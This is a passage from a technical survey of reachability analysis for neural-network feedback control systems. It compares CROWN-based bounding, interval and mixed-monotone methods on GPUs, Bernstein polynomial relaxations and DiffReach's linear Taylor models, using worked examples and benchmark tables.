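Joint CROWN does not need parallel lines. The upper line is still (x+1)/2, and the lower line is αx for some α between 0 and 1. The bounds on the two outputs are then

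a: from −α to 1, with width 1 + α

a − x: from −(1 − α) to 1, with width 2 − α

The widths add up to 3 for every α. Slope 0 is best for a and slope 1 is best for a − x, so no single slope is best for both. CROWN's standard rule picks the slope from the ReLU's input range alone, so both outputs get the same slope. α-CROWN can tune the slope separately for each output, which gives α = 0 for a, α = 1 for a − x, and exact bounds for both.

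A stepwise method cannot do this because it must choose the lines for ReLU(x) in the first step, before the second step's coefficients are available. Running α-CROWN inside each step does not help, since in the first step it would minimize the range of a, which gives slope 0, the wrong slope for a − x. Forward and backward propagation differ in the same way inside a single network. Shen and Chou describe carrying linear Taylor models through a network as forward propagation of this kind, with each layer relaxed independently. DiffReach avoids this within a step by running CROWN backward, but it still propagates bounds forward from one step to the next.

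The example is deliberately unfavourable to stepwise methods because its two outputs need opposite slopes. In a ten-step test with a randomly initialised network, Shen and Chou found joint CROWN to be only slightly tighter than their affine enclosures.

### How errors compound

With a real network, nearly every step adds some relaxation error to an affine enclosure, and this error accumulates in the remainder r. The next step has to account for r as well as the new error. Shen and Chou do this by treating r as a second input. They substitute c + Az + r for the network's input, which gives a function of two variables, z and r, each in a box. CROWN returns a linear bound with one set of coefficients for z and another for r. The part in z stays linear, and its coefficients become the new matrix. Interval arithmetic turns the part in r into an interval, which goes into the new remainder.

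The linear part thus escapes wrapping, but the remainder does not, since it is itself a box that the method restarts at every step. Suppose that each step of the 45-degree rotation also involves a relaxation error of up to 0.01 in either direction for each variable. If ρ is the largest error the remainder allows in each variable, one step gives

ρ(t+1) = √2·ρ(t) + 0.01

ρ starts at zero and reaches 0.36 after eight steps. Under joint propagation, the errors from those steps add up to only 0.097, because it multiplies each error by the combined effect of all later steps, and a rotation by any multiple of 45 degrees stretches a box by a factor of at most √2. An affine enclosure therefore only delays wrapping, and the length of the delay depends on how small the remainder stays.

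Looser sets also make the relaxations worse. Suppose the states that a system can actually reach at some step produce inputs between 0.2 and 1 at one ReLU. The ReLU is on for all of them, so it is linear and adds no error. If the computed set is slightly too large and the range becomes [−0.2, 1.4], the ReLU is unstable, and the upper line of its relaxation is 0.175 above the function at zero. This error widens the next set, which can make more units unstable. *TTT* (2024), which presents a method for deciding when to use joint propagation, notes that small early errors compound this way over many steps, so its method tries to keep the first few sets tight.

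For products, sines and other smooth functions, the relaxation error grows roughly with the square of the input range. This can create a threshold. As a simple model, suppose each step halves the width w of a set but adds an error of w²:

w(t+1) = 0.5·w(t) + w(t)²

If w starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.08 after six steps, but if it starts at 0.6, it rises to 8.9 and keeps accelerating. The threshold is 0.5, where the squared term adds back exactly what the halving removes. A modest increase in the size of the initial set, or in the error per step, can therefore turn a useful bound into one that grows without limit, even if the system's actual trajectories converge in both cases.

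*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) shows this kind of blow-up for a learned motion planner with three hidden layers of 256 units. The simulated trajectories stay together while the computed sets grow uncontrollably. The paper also compares controllers of different sizes. Larger networks tracked the training data more closely and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger, so a better controller can be harder to verify.

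Joint propagation is still partly subject to this feedback, because it requires an input range for every nonlinear unit at every step. Finding all these ranges with backward passes takes a lot of computation, so CLIPPER first runs through all the steps with restarted boxes and uses those boxes to set the ranges of the plant's nonlinear terms. It then propagates linear bounds jointly through the whole run. This second pass keeps the relations between steps, but its relaxations cover ranges that wrapping has already inflated.

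### An early measurement on the double integrator

The other large source of error is bounding the controller and the plant separately. The 2021 double-integrator test by Everett and colleagues, which showed how much this costs, also tried tighter control ranges, a slower type of solver and input splitting. The system's position p and velocity v change as follows:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) + 0.5·u(t)

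v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

The controller was a network with two hidden layers of five ReLUs each. It was trained to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising a short plan. The table gives the results for a five-step run on a desktop CPU. The error is again the excess area relative to the smallest box around sampled states.

| Method | Controller and plant | Pieces of the initial set | Time (seconds) | Error |
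|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 1 | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separate | 1 | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | together | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP-Partition | together | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP-Partition | together | 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP both use CROWN, but Reach-LP's error is 400 times smaller because it keeps the control as a function of the state. CL-SG-IBP treats the controller separately, as CL-CROWN does, but finds a tighter range of controls by bounding the network on many small pieces of its input, guided by simulations. Its error is about a ninth of CL-CROWN's, and it takes almost 40 times as long. For this system, preserving the connection between state and control reduced the error far more than tightening the range of controls did.

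Reach-SDP also analyses controller and plant together, but it solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This gives tighter bounds than CROWN here, with about an eighth of Reach-LP's error, but takes about 2,500 times as long as Reach-LP. Reach-LP-Partition, which splits the initial set into 16 pieces, has a smaller error than Reach-SDP (34 against 207) and takes less than a hundredth of the time. The difference in running time between Reach-SDP and Reach-LP grows for deeper networks. With ten hidden layers, Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP stayed below 0.75 seconds.

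Even so, an error of 1,590 after five steps is enormous. Reach-LP keeps the link between state and control within each step, but it restarts from a box after every step, so wrapping still affects it. A calculation without any network indicates how much of the error wrapping could cause on this plant. Take the linear controller u = −0.4p − v. The closed loop is then

p(t+1) = 0.8·p(t) + 0.5·v(t)

v(t+1) = −0.4·p(t)

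Suppose p starts within ±1 and v within ±0.4. The largest possible next position is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, and the largest next velocity is 0.4, so the next box is identical to the first. A tool that restarts from a box at each step will therefore return this same box at every step. The true set shrinks quickly, because the controller drives every state toward zero. After five steps, the true position is within ±0.027 and the true velocity within ±0.042. The box is then 37 times too wide in position and almost 10 times too wide in velocity, an error of about 350 on the measure in the table.

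The controllers and starting sets differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that wrapping alone can produce errors in the hundreds on a double integrator within five steps, even when each step has the tightest possible box. Reach-SDP's lower error suggests that relaxing the network also contributed. Everett and colleagues proposed replacing the step-by-step recursion with a method that computes the set n steps ahead at once.

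All these methods are now dated as tools, but analysing the controller and plant separately is still a weakness. On the 2025 benchmarks that Akinwande and colleagues used, CORA and CLIPPER, the two tools that use a single representation for both, solved the most problems. They had the tightest final sets on eight of them, while tools that analyse the two parts separately had the tightest on two.

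### N-step and one-shot reachability

Nath and colleagues define an N-step set as the result of composing N copies of the closed loop and bounding the composition as one function. Setting N = 1 gives the usual stepwise method, which restarts after every step, and setting N to the length of the whole run gives one-shot reachability, which never restarts. A larger N gives tighter sets because the tool encloses the states in a box less often, but it also makes the computation graph larger.

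Nath and colleagues use the one-shot version to certify robots that follow plans from large generative models, such as diffusion models. These models can have millions of parameters, which makes them far too large to verify, so the team takes one fixed plan from the model and verifies a small controller that steers the robot along it. For 100 time steps, they build a single graph with 100 copies of the controller and the plant, and auto_LiRPA bounds the state at every step as a linear function of the graph's inputs.

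Those inputs also include any unknown disturbances. If wind can push the robot at each step, each push is a separate input with its own range. A linear bound on the state at step 100 then has coefficients for the initial state and for 100 disturbances. This preserves the relationship between an early gust and the controller's later corrections. Restarting from a box would lose that relationship, because a box treats the resulting position and velocity as unrelated ranges. However, the number of inputs grows with the length of the run.

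The controllers had to be very small, usually with two hidden layers of eight units. On a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 GPU, computing the sets took 101 seconds for a unicycle model with known equations. It took 2,153 seconds for five seconds of flight by a 12-variable quadcopter, with the initial set split into four pieces. Joint propagation over 100 steps is therefore possible for a small controller, but it is far too slow to repeat while a robot is moving. The speed is acceptable here because the sets are computed in advance and the plans that pass are stored.

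In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) test a ground robot that has to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps. Its controller has three hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 ReLUs. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, joint propagation computed the first 40 sets in 390 seconds and then ran out of memory. They estimate that all 52 would have taken 864 seconds. These two times fit growth with the cube of the number of steps, as expected if the tool computes each set from scratch, since CROWN's work for one set grows with the square of the depth and the tool has to repeat it for every step.

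Several methods therefore alternate between one-step and joint calculations. *OVERT* gives the example of computing nine sets one step at a time and then bounding step 10 jointly from the set at step 1. The joint calculation skips the boxes in between, so their looseness does not carry over directly. The tool then repeats the pattern from the tighter set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses the same alternation for sets computed backward from a target, where boxes also compound errors. *TTT* chooses the schedule automatically. Given a time budget, it first searches for the longest stretch of steps that the tool can bound jointly, and then decides where to place the joint calculations and how many steps each covers.

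A regular schedule can still fail to prove safety. Rober and How tried one on the ground robot, with a joint calculation every ten steps and restarted boxes in between. It finished in 9.7 seconds, but two of the sets near the end overlapped an obstacle. The boxes just before the next joint calculation have gone longest without a correction, so whether a proof succeeds can depend on where the robot is at those steps. When Rober and How varied the interval from 6 to 24 steps, the schedule proved safety only at 8. At 6 and 7, it restarted too often to control wrapping.

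The CARV method uses the obstacles to decide when to compute a tighter set. It starts with restarted boxes and ignores their looseness as long as they stay clear of every obstacle. If a box overlaps an obstacle, CARV recomputes that set jointly from an earlier step, up to a fixed number of steps back. If one joint calculation cannot reach back to the initial set, CARV chains several together, so some wrapping remains. On the ground robot, boxes alone were enough for the first 35 steps. With joint calculations of at most ten steps, CARV proved the whole run safe in 9.3 seconds, and it also succeeded with all the other limits tested from 8 steps up.

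## Interval and polynomial methods on the GPU

Enclosing reachable sets in boxes adds error that can build up from step to step, which is called the wrapping effect. Cutting a set into smaller boxes reduces this error, and propagating a box takes so little computation that a GPU can process thousands at once. A GPU can also do more arithmetic for each bound, for example by enclosing a network's output between curves instead of straight lines.

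### Interval bounds from ordinary code

immrax, the JAX toolbox by Harapanahalli and colleagues, takes the first approach. Its basic object is the inclusion function, which takes the lower and upper corners of a box and returns bounds on a function f over that box. The user writes f as ordinary JAX code, and a transformation called `natif` converts it automatically to interval arithmetic. The dependency problem remains, but the result is another JAX function, which the user can compile, run on many boxes in parallel, or differentiate.

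A second transformation, `jacif`, uses derivatives. Let x° be a point in the box, and let J be a matrix of intervals that contains every value of f's derivatives over the box. Then for every x in the box,

f(x) ∈ f(x°) + J·(x − x°)

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan give the theory behind much of immrax in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023). They note that the excess width of plain interval bounds generally shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, while the excess width of derivative-based bounds shrinks with the square of the box's width. Halving the width of a small box therefore cuts the excess width of derivative-based bounds to about a quarter.

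On a larger box, the result depends on the expansion point x°. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1], each derivative lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Expanding around the centre gives [−0.24, 0.24], which is looser than the plain interval result of [−0.22, 0.22]. Because the function increases in both variables, expanding from the lower corner gives the exact minimum, −0.18, and expanding from the upper corner gives the exact maximum, 0.22. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore expand from corners and combine the results. A "mixed" version changes one variable at a time, so some derivatives need bounds over only part of the box.

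### One trajectory for a whole box

To follow a box through continuous time, immrax uses mixed monotone reachability. A system is monotone if raising the starting state never lowers any later state. In such a system, simulating the two extreme corners of a box is enough to bound every other trajectory. Most systems are not monotone, since raising one variable can push another down. The mixed version therefore computes each lower limit using whichever values of the other variables make it fall fastest. It replaces n uncertain variables with their 2n lower and upper limits, which evolve together.

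Let a and b be the lower and upper corners of the box at time τ, and let W be the range of any disturbance. For a box from p to q, the inclusion function gives a lower bound Lᵢ(p, q, W) and an upper bound Uᵢ(p, q, W) on the rate of change of variable i. The embedding equations are

daᵢ/dτ = Lᵢ(a, b[i→aᵢ], W)

dbᵢ/dτ = Uᵢ(a[i→bᵢ], b, W)

for every i from 1 to n. Here b[i→aᵢ] is the corner b with its i-th entry replaced by aᵢ, and a[i→bᵢ] is defined the same way.

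The replacement reduces the box to one of its faces. A trajectory can cross the lower limit of variable i only where xᵢ = aᵢ, so the limit can move at the minimum of dxᵢ/dτ over that face. For dx/dτ = −x starting from [−1, 1], the lower limit follows da/dτ = −a and rises toward zero as the true set shrinks. Without the replacement, it would follow da/dτ = −b, and the box would grow exponentially even though every trajectory converges.

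Jafarpour and colleagues prove that a single solution of these 2n equations, started at the corners of the initial box, encloses every trajectory of the original system. The proof covers the exact solution, but immrax solves the equations numerically. Its vehicle example uses Euler's method, which holds the rate of change constant over each 0.125-second step. For dx/dτ = −x starting from ±1, twelve such steps give ±0.201, while the true set at 1.5 seconds is ±0.223, so the computed box is too small and therefore unsound.

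Sampled trajectories may not reveal this error. The code in immrax's *Efficient Reachability on a Neural Network Controlled Vehicle Using GPU Parallelization* simulates its comparison trajectories with the same solver and step size, so they share the error. immrax also offers Tsit5, a higher-order solver that is normally much more accurate but does not bound its error. Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto propose a verified interval solver that runs entirely inside one GPU kernel, a single program that the GPU executes on many pieces of data in parallel.

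### Keeping the control linked to the state

With a neural controller in the loop, the inclusion function also needs bounds on the network. CROWN provides these as linear functions of the state. How much they help depends on how the tool combines them with the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with a linear example:

dx₁/dτ = −2x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dτ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The goal is to find a box that no trajectory can leave. Let the box be |x₁| ≤ r₁, |x₂| ≤ r₂. The first equation requires r₁ to be at least r₂/2. The second requires that dx₂/dτ is never positive on the face x₂ = r₂. The table gives each method's upper bound on that rate.

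| Method | Largest dx₂/dτ on the face | Condition on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Use any control that occurs in the box | 4r₁ + r₂ | none works |
| Use only controls that occur on the face | 4r₁ − 5r₂ | r₁ ≤ 1.25r₂ |
| Add state and control terms first | 2r₁ − 5r₂ | r₁ ≤ 2.5r₂ |

The first method fails completely, even though the plant is stable and the controller makes it converge faster. The second, called interconnection-based, captures part of the link between the state and the control by using the fact that x₂ is large on the upper face, where the control pushes down. But it still lets x₁ have different values in the plant and the controller. The third, called interaction-based, adds the direct effect of x₁ (+1) to its effect through the control (−3) before computing the worst case.

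For a nonlinear plant, the interaction-based method uses derivative bounds to make the same addition. With one state and one control, let a and c be their lower limits. Suppose f rises by at least j per unit of state and at least k per unit of control, where k is positive. If CROWN proves that the control is at least Cx + d, then

f(x, u) ≥ f(a, c) + j(x − a) + k(Cx + d − c)

The coefficient of x is j + kC, so a positive j and a negative C partly cancel. CROWN's linear bounds replace the controller, so only the plant has to be differentiable.

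Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the interaction-based box always lies inside the interconnection-based one for linear plants, but this guarantee does not extend to nonlinear plants. On a bicycle model of a vehicle, the interaction-based method was tighter at first but got worse over longer runs, because derivative bounds loosen as the box grows. The overlap of the two boxes was tighter than either alone, and the mixed derivative bounds also helped considerably with little effect on run time.

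Since the method tracks only 2n numbers, it can handle many state variables. Jafarpour and colleagues tested it on a CPU with a platoon of 50 vehicles, which has 200 state variables, over 1.5 seconds. The interconnection-based method took 2.4 seconds and the interaction-based method took 46 seconds. The polynomial-based tool POLAR took 4,256 seconds. The toolbox JuliaReach failed at this size, although it was the fastest for a single vehicle. However, only the lead vehicle had a neural controller, and the comparison with the other tools covers run time but not tightness.

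### The vehicle example

Harapanahalli and colleagues reimplemented the interaction-based method in immrax to measure the effect of compilation and a GPU. The bicycle model has four state variables: two position coordinates, heading and speed. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units sets the acceleration and steering angle. It imitates a model predictive controller that drives the vehicle to the origin around a circular obstacle. The initial box allows ±0.05 in each position coordinate and ±0.01 in heading and speed, and the run lasts 1.5 seconds.

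They cut each of the four initial ranges into one to six equal parts, which gives 1 to 1,296 pieces. The computer had a Ryzen 5 5600X processor and an RTX 3070 graphics card. The table gives average run times in seconds, excluding compilation time for immrax. ReachMM, the group's earlier CPU program, is not compiled.

| Pieces | ReachMM, Euler | immrax on CPU, Euler | immrax on GPU, Euler | immrax on GPU, Tsit5 |
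|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.098 |
| 16 | 0.690 | 0.143 | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| 81 | 3.44 | 0.627 | 0.031 | 0.187 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 1.44 | 0.049 | 0.302 |
| 625 | 27.1 | 4.60 | 0.095 | 0.588 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 | 1.13 |

For a single piece, the GPU is slower than the CPU because most of it is idle. Going from 1 piece to 16 adds only about 16 percent to the GPU time. Between 625 and 1,296 pieces, the time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, which suggests that the GPU is fully occupied. At 1,296 pieces, immrax is about 5 times as fast as ReachMM on the CPU, and it runs 56 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU.

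The method suits batching because every piece is a list of eight numbers that goes through the same operations for the same number of steps, independently of the other pieces.

Splitting makes the sets tighter, but this example doesn't need it to prove safety, because even the single uncut box avoids the obstacle. Splitting this finely is impractical for larger systems. A quadcopter has 12 variables, and cutting each one's range into six would give about 2.2 billion pieces.

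immrax can also differentiate its bounds, so an optimiser can adjust a controller until the computed sets meet a goal. Harapanahalli and colleagues used this to swing up a pendulum whose motor torque could be off by 2 percent. The optimiser chose a torque sequence and feedback gains that brought the entire computed box to within 5 degrees of upright. Setup and compilation took 148 seconds, and the 100 optimisation steps then took 2.6. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, train a neural controller together with a proof that its trajectories converge toward one another. The proof requires 2ⁿ corner checks, which a GPU can run in parallel.

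### Why the boxes still wrap

The embedding equations keep the set in the shape of a box at every instant, so wrapping acts continuously. Consider steady rotation, dx₁/dτ = −x₂ and dx₂/dτ = x₁. The four embedding equations are

da₁/dτ = −b₂, db₁/dτ = −a₂

da₂/dτ = a₁, db₂/dτ = b₁

If both variables start within ±1, the solution is a box with limits ±e^τ. After one full turn, at τ = 2π, every state is back where it started, but the box is about 535 times too wide. Rotating in eight steps of 45 degrees made the box 16 times too wide, because the method boxed the set only eight times per turn. A better inclusion function would not help, since the one here already gives the tightest possible rates.

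Splitting reduces the error only in proportion to the width of the pieces, because each piece also grows 535-fold. To bring the union within 10 percent of the true width after one turn, a tool would have to cut each range into about 5,300 parts, or 28 million pieces for just two variables.

Jafarpour and colleagues met this kind of limit on standard benchmarks from a 2022 competition. They verified three but not the others, and they attribute the failures to long time horizons and accumulated error. For one of the three, they added the redundant variables x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose ranges cut off corners of the box. This idea is related to lifted interval refinement.

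How loose boxes are depends heavily on the system, as tests on neural ODEs show. In a neural ODE, a network gives the state's rate of change directly. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) compares mixed monotone boxes with CORA's zonotopes and with NNV 2.0, which uses star sets, another kind of flat-sided set that can tilt. On a two-variable spiral, computing the boxes took about a thirtieth of CORA's time, but their looseness score was 24.59 against CORA's 1.61. On a five-variable system whose states settle toward a fixed point, the boxes took about a sixteenth of CORA's time. They scored between 1.79 and 2.30, compared with 1.11 to 1.33 for CORA, and were tighter than NNV 2.0's sets on all three pairs of variables reported. Wrapping is a likely reason for the difference between the two systems, since the spiral rotates the set.

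Sayed and colleagues also tried stopping after each short interval and restarting from the resulting box. This took almost 100 times as long on the spiral and gave the same score. That is expected, because the embedding system's state is the box itself, so restarting from it continues the same trajectory. Enclosing only the boundary of the initial set worked better. A neural ODE maps this boundary to the boundary of the reachable set, so enclosing it is enough to locate the outer limits. This halved the looseness score on the spiral but took about four times as long as using a single box, and it made no difference on the other system. In a follow-up, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel present TNODEV, a verifier that splits the initial set and schedules the pieces in parallel.

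### Polynomial bounds with BERN-NN-IBF

Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, in *BERN-NN-IBF*, use the GPU to tighten the relaxation of the network itself. They enclose each ReLU between polynomials written in Bernstein form. For a quadratic on an interval rescaled to t between 0 and 1, this form is

b₀(1−t)² + 2b₁t(1−t) + b₂t²

The weights on the three coefficients are never negative and always add up to 1, so the polynomial's value is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest. This gives a range without a search for the true minimum and maximum.

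For a ReLU with input range [−1, 1], the upper quadratic's coefficients are the ReLU's values at −1, 0 and 1, which are 0, 0 and 1. This quadratic equals (x+1)²/4, so its value at x = 0 is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for CROWN's upper line. The lower quadratic is x(x+1)/2. The area between the two curves is 1/3, compared with 1 for CROWN's two lines. The curves are not tighter everywhere, since the lower one dips to −0.125 although the ReLU is never negative. The gain also depends on the input range. If one end is more than twice as far from zero as the other, the formula that Fatnassi and colleagues use gives a straight lower line, either 0 or x, as CROWN does.

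Composing the polynomials takes a lot of memory and computation because each layer of quadratics doubles the degree. After four layers, the bounds can have degree 16 in every input variable. For a four-variable state, a full table of coefficients then has 17⁴, or 83,521, entries for each bound, compared with five for a linear bound.

BERN-NN-IBF saves memory by storing a polynomial as a sum of terms, each a product of one-variable polynomials. With 10 variables and degree 3, one such term takes 40 numbers instead of about a million. In a test on five-layer networks with GPU memory limited to 10 GB, the older version of the tool ran out of memory at 6 inputs, while the new one handled 25.

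In this format, multiplying a polynomial with s terms by one with t terms produces s × t terms. Repeated multiplication can therefore make the number of terms grow exponentially, although Fatnassi and colleagues report that this did not happen in practice. Finding the smallest and largest coefficients still generally requires computing every entry of the full table. The program divides these entries among GPU threads and never stores the whole table, which saves memory but does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

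Fatnassi and colleagues compared the tool with α-CROWN on six networks from control benchmarks, using A100 GPUs. Looseness here is the width of the output range divided by the volume of the input box, averaged over five boxes.

| Network | α-CROWN, seconds | BERN-NN-IBF, seconds | α-CROWN, looseness | BERN-NN-IBF, looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 0.22 | 3.64 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 0.48 | 8.57 | 9.00 |
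| 3 | 2.88 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.30 | 15.87 | 7.16 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 7.66 | 77.73 | 42.75 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 0.54 | 3.26 | 2.14 |

α-CROWN gave tighter bounds on networks 2 and 3, although the paper describes the polynomial bounds as invariably the most accurate. BERN-NN-IBF was faster on every network except the fifth, and it was both faster and tighter across ten properties of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs.

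The comparison may understate CROWN's performance. CROWN's run time hardly changes between networks, which suggests that much of that time is fixed overhead. Symbolic interval analysis, a simpler linear method, also produced tighter bounds than the α-CROWN baseline on four of the six networks, in about a hundredth of a second. That would be surprising if the baseline had been tuned to give its best bounds.

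These tests bound a single pass through a network, whereas reachability analysis must repeat the calculation at every time step. Polynomials in the initial state could preserve curved relationships between variables that boxes and linear bounds lose, but their degree would double at each hidden layer. With two hidden layers per step, it could exceed one million after ten steps, even with a linear plant. A tool that carries polynomials through time therefore has to limit their degree and move the terms it cuts off into an interval remainder.

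## How DiffReach combines Taylor models with CROWN

A Taylor model pairs a polynomial p with an interval I that bounds the polynomial's approximation error. The pair (p, I) encloses a function f over a box D if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. For example, p(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 and I = [−0.019, 0.024] enclose eˣ on [−0.5, 0.5]. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents a reachability tool of the same name, that p can be any polynomial approximation, not just one from a Taylor series.

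A program can add, multiply and compose Taylor models. Multiplying raises the degree, so the program drops every term above a chosen order, bounds the dropped terms over the box, and adds the resulting interval to the remainder. A higher order keeps more of the curvature in the polynomial.

The number of terms makes Taylor models awkward to run on a GPU. A quadrotor with 12 state variables has 13 variables once time is included. A full polynomial of degree 4 in 13 variables has 2,380 terms, and each state variable needs its own polynomial. Classical tools store the terms in lists whose length changes from one operation to the next. A CPU handles such lists well, but a compiled GPU program needs arrays whose size is known in advance.

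### Two fixed-size forms

DiffReach avoids the problem by allowing only two kinds of polynomial. Shen and Chou write every set in one of these forms:

F(z) = c + Az + I

F(z) = c + Az + Bτz + I

For n state variables, z holds n coordinates that identify a point in the starting set, plus the time τ since the current step began. The vector c is the centre, A and B are matrices with n rows and n + 1 columns, and I is the remainder, typically centred on zero. For the 72-variable swarm of quadrotors, A and B have 5,256 entries each, while a full set of quadratic terms would need 194,472 coefficients.

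The Bτz term represents how the linear part changes during a step. For example, if dx/dτ = −x with x₀ in [−1, 1], then x is close to x₀ − τx₀ shortly after the start. The product τx₀ is not linear in z and τ together, and over a step of length 0.1, any linear approximation of it has a worst-case error of at least 0.05. The Bτz term represents the product exactly, so the largest missing term is τ²x₀/2, which is at most 0.005.

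Neither form can store a product of two state coordinates. For example,

(1 + 0.1z₁)(1 + 0.1z₂) = 1 + 0.1z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.01z₁z₂

and the last term has to go into the remainder as ±0.01. If both ranges double, this error quadruples. The quadrotor's equations multiply its rotation rates together, so the fixed size costs little while the sets are small and much more once they have grown. A classical second-order Taylor model would keep z₁z₂ as a symbol, and a later step might cancel it.

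### Passing a set through a network

For neural networks, DiffReach uses CROWN's backward pass from the JAX library jax_verify. CROWN can't be combined directly with linear Taylor models because it requires its input set to be a box and returns two linear functions with different slopes, whereas a linear Taylor model has only one matrix.

Shen and Chou treat the formula x = c + Az + r as an extra linear layer in front of the network, whose inputs z and r each range over a box. CROWN handles linear layers exactly, so this layer adds no error. It can also give tighter bounds than a box around the state. Suppose two state variables both equal z, with z in [−1, 1], and a hidden unit takes their difference as input. A box around the state would give that unit an input range of [−2, 2], but in terms of z its input is always zero, so the unit needs no relaxation.

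The output requires CROWN's upper and lower functions to have the same slope, so Shen and Chou impose this restriction. One way to guarantee it is to put parallel lines around every ReLU, as the older method Fast-Lin did. The sign of a weight then no longer affects which slope the backward pass uses, so a single set of coefficients serves both bounds. However, for a ReLU with input range [−1, 3], the area between the lines rises from 2 to 3. There is also no separate lower slope for α-CROWN to tune. A newer immrax method for polytopes also runs CROWN with equal slopes, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers an annual friendly competition between reachability tools.

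CROWN now returns bounds of the form

W_z·z + W_r·r + b₁ ≤ network output ≤ W_z·z + W_r·r + b₂

W_z becomes the new matrix, and the range of W_r·r plus [b₁, b₂] becomes the new remainder. Turning r into an interval keeps the arrays the same size, whereas keeping it as a symbol would add inputs with every pass through a network. However, the control and the state no longer share r.

A one-variable loop is enough to put numbers on these choices. Let x = z + r, with z in [−1, 1] and r in [−0.2, 0.2]. Let the controller be u = −ReLU(x) and the next state x + u. The ReLU's input range is [−1.2, 1.2], so the parallel lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.6, and

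u = −0.5z + [−0.7, 0.1]

The ReLU contributes 0.6 of the remainder's width of 0.8, and the old r contributes the other 0.2. Adding x gives 0.5z + [−0.9, 0.3], the second row of the table.

| Method | Range of x + u | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only an interval of controls to the plant | [−2.4, 1.2] | 3.6 |
| Bound the controller alone, as a linear Taylor model | [−1.4, 0.8] | 2.2 |
| Put controller and plant in one CROWN graph, equal slopes | [−1.2, 0.6] | 1.8 |
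| Put controller and plant in one CROWN graph, ordinary slopes | [−1.2, 0] | 1.2 |

Ordinary CROWN gives the true range. Using equal slopes adds 0.6 to the width, and bounding the controller separately adds another 0.4. The 0.4 comes from the dependency problem again, this time only in the remainder, because the two Taylor models treat r's contributions to x (coefficient 1) and u (coefficient −0.5) as unrelated errors. The method still keeps most of the improvement over an interval of controls because z still cancels.

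### Stepping through discrete time

The discrete-time algorithm needs little beyond this network step. It takes a model of the dynamics, a box of initial states and a list of planned actions.

1. It writes the initial box as a linear Taylor model, with c at the centre and the half-widths on the diagonal of A.
2. For each time step, it inserts that step's planned action into the model and runs CROWN on the result, with the current Taylor model as input. This gives the Taylor model of the next state.
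3. It evaluates the new Taylor model over z to get a box, which a planner can compare with obstacles.

The box is only an output, and the next step starts from the Taylor model. CROWN bounds the whole one-step model at once, as in the third row of the table. This matters for learned models of the form x + NN(x), where the direct effect of x and its effect through the network may partly cancel.

The actions are fixed numbers, so the calculation includes no feedback to correct deviations from the plan. If the dynamics push nearby states apart, the true reachable set also spreads, so a wide result is not evidence that the bound is loose. Shen and Chou note that the same interface could handle a feedback controller in discrete time.

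### Flowpipes in continuous time

For a plant whose state keeps changing between control updates, DiffReach divides each control interval into K shorter steps of length h and alternates between the network and the plant.

At each control update, DiffReach evaluates the current Taylor model and runs CROWN on the controller, which gives the control as a linear function of z plus an interval. It then appends the control to the state as extra variables whose rate of change is zero, to hold the control constant. State and control depend on the same z, so they can still cancel inside the plant's equations. However, CROWN bounds the controller by itself, so the second row of the table applies.

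DiffReach then builds a flowpipe, which is a chain of Taylor models that each cover every moment of one short step. The polynomial part comes from Picard iteration, a standard way to approximate the solution of a differential equation. It starts with a guess g₀ and repeatedly substitutes the latest guess into the equation:

gⱼ₊₁(x₀, τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(gⱼ(x₀, s)) ds

After each round, DiffReach drops the terms that its format cannot represent. For dx/dτ = −x, the first round turns the constant guess x₀ into x₀ − τx₀. The next round adds τ²x₀/2, which DiffReach drops.

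That polynomial is only an approximation, and the remainder has to make up the difference. DiffReach guesses a remainder, runs the Picard formula once more on the polynomial with the remainder attached, and checks whether the error that comes out fits inside the guess. Let h = 0.1 and let x₀ lie in [−1, 1]. For a guess of ±e, the formula returns an error of at most

0.005 + 0.1e

A guess of 0.001 produces 0.0051, which is larger than the guess, so the program has to enlarge it. A guess of 0.01 produces 0.006, which is within the guess. The program can then try 0.006, which gives 0.0056, and continue until the value settles near 0.00556. The exact solution is never more than 0.0048 from the polynomial, so the remainder is sound and about 15 percent too large.

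The check works because the true solution is the only function that the Picard formula leaves unchanged. If the formula maps every function in the tube p + I to a function in the tube, then every result of applying it repeatedly to one of them is also in the tube. These results converge to the true solution, so the true solution is in the tube too. The Euler steps in immrax's vehicle example have no such check, so they can produce boxes that are too small for this same equation.

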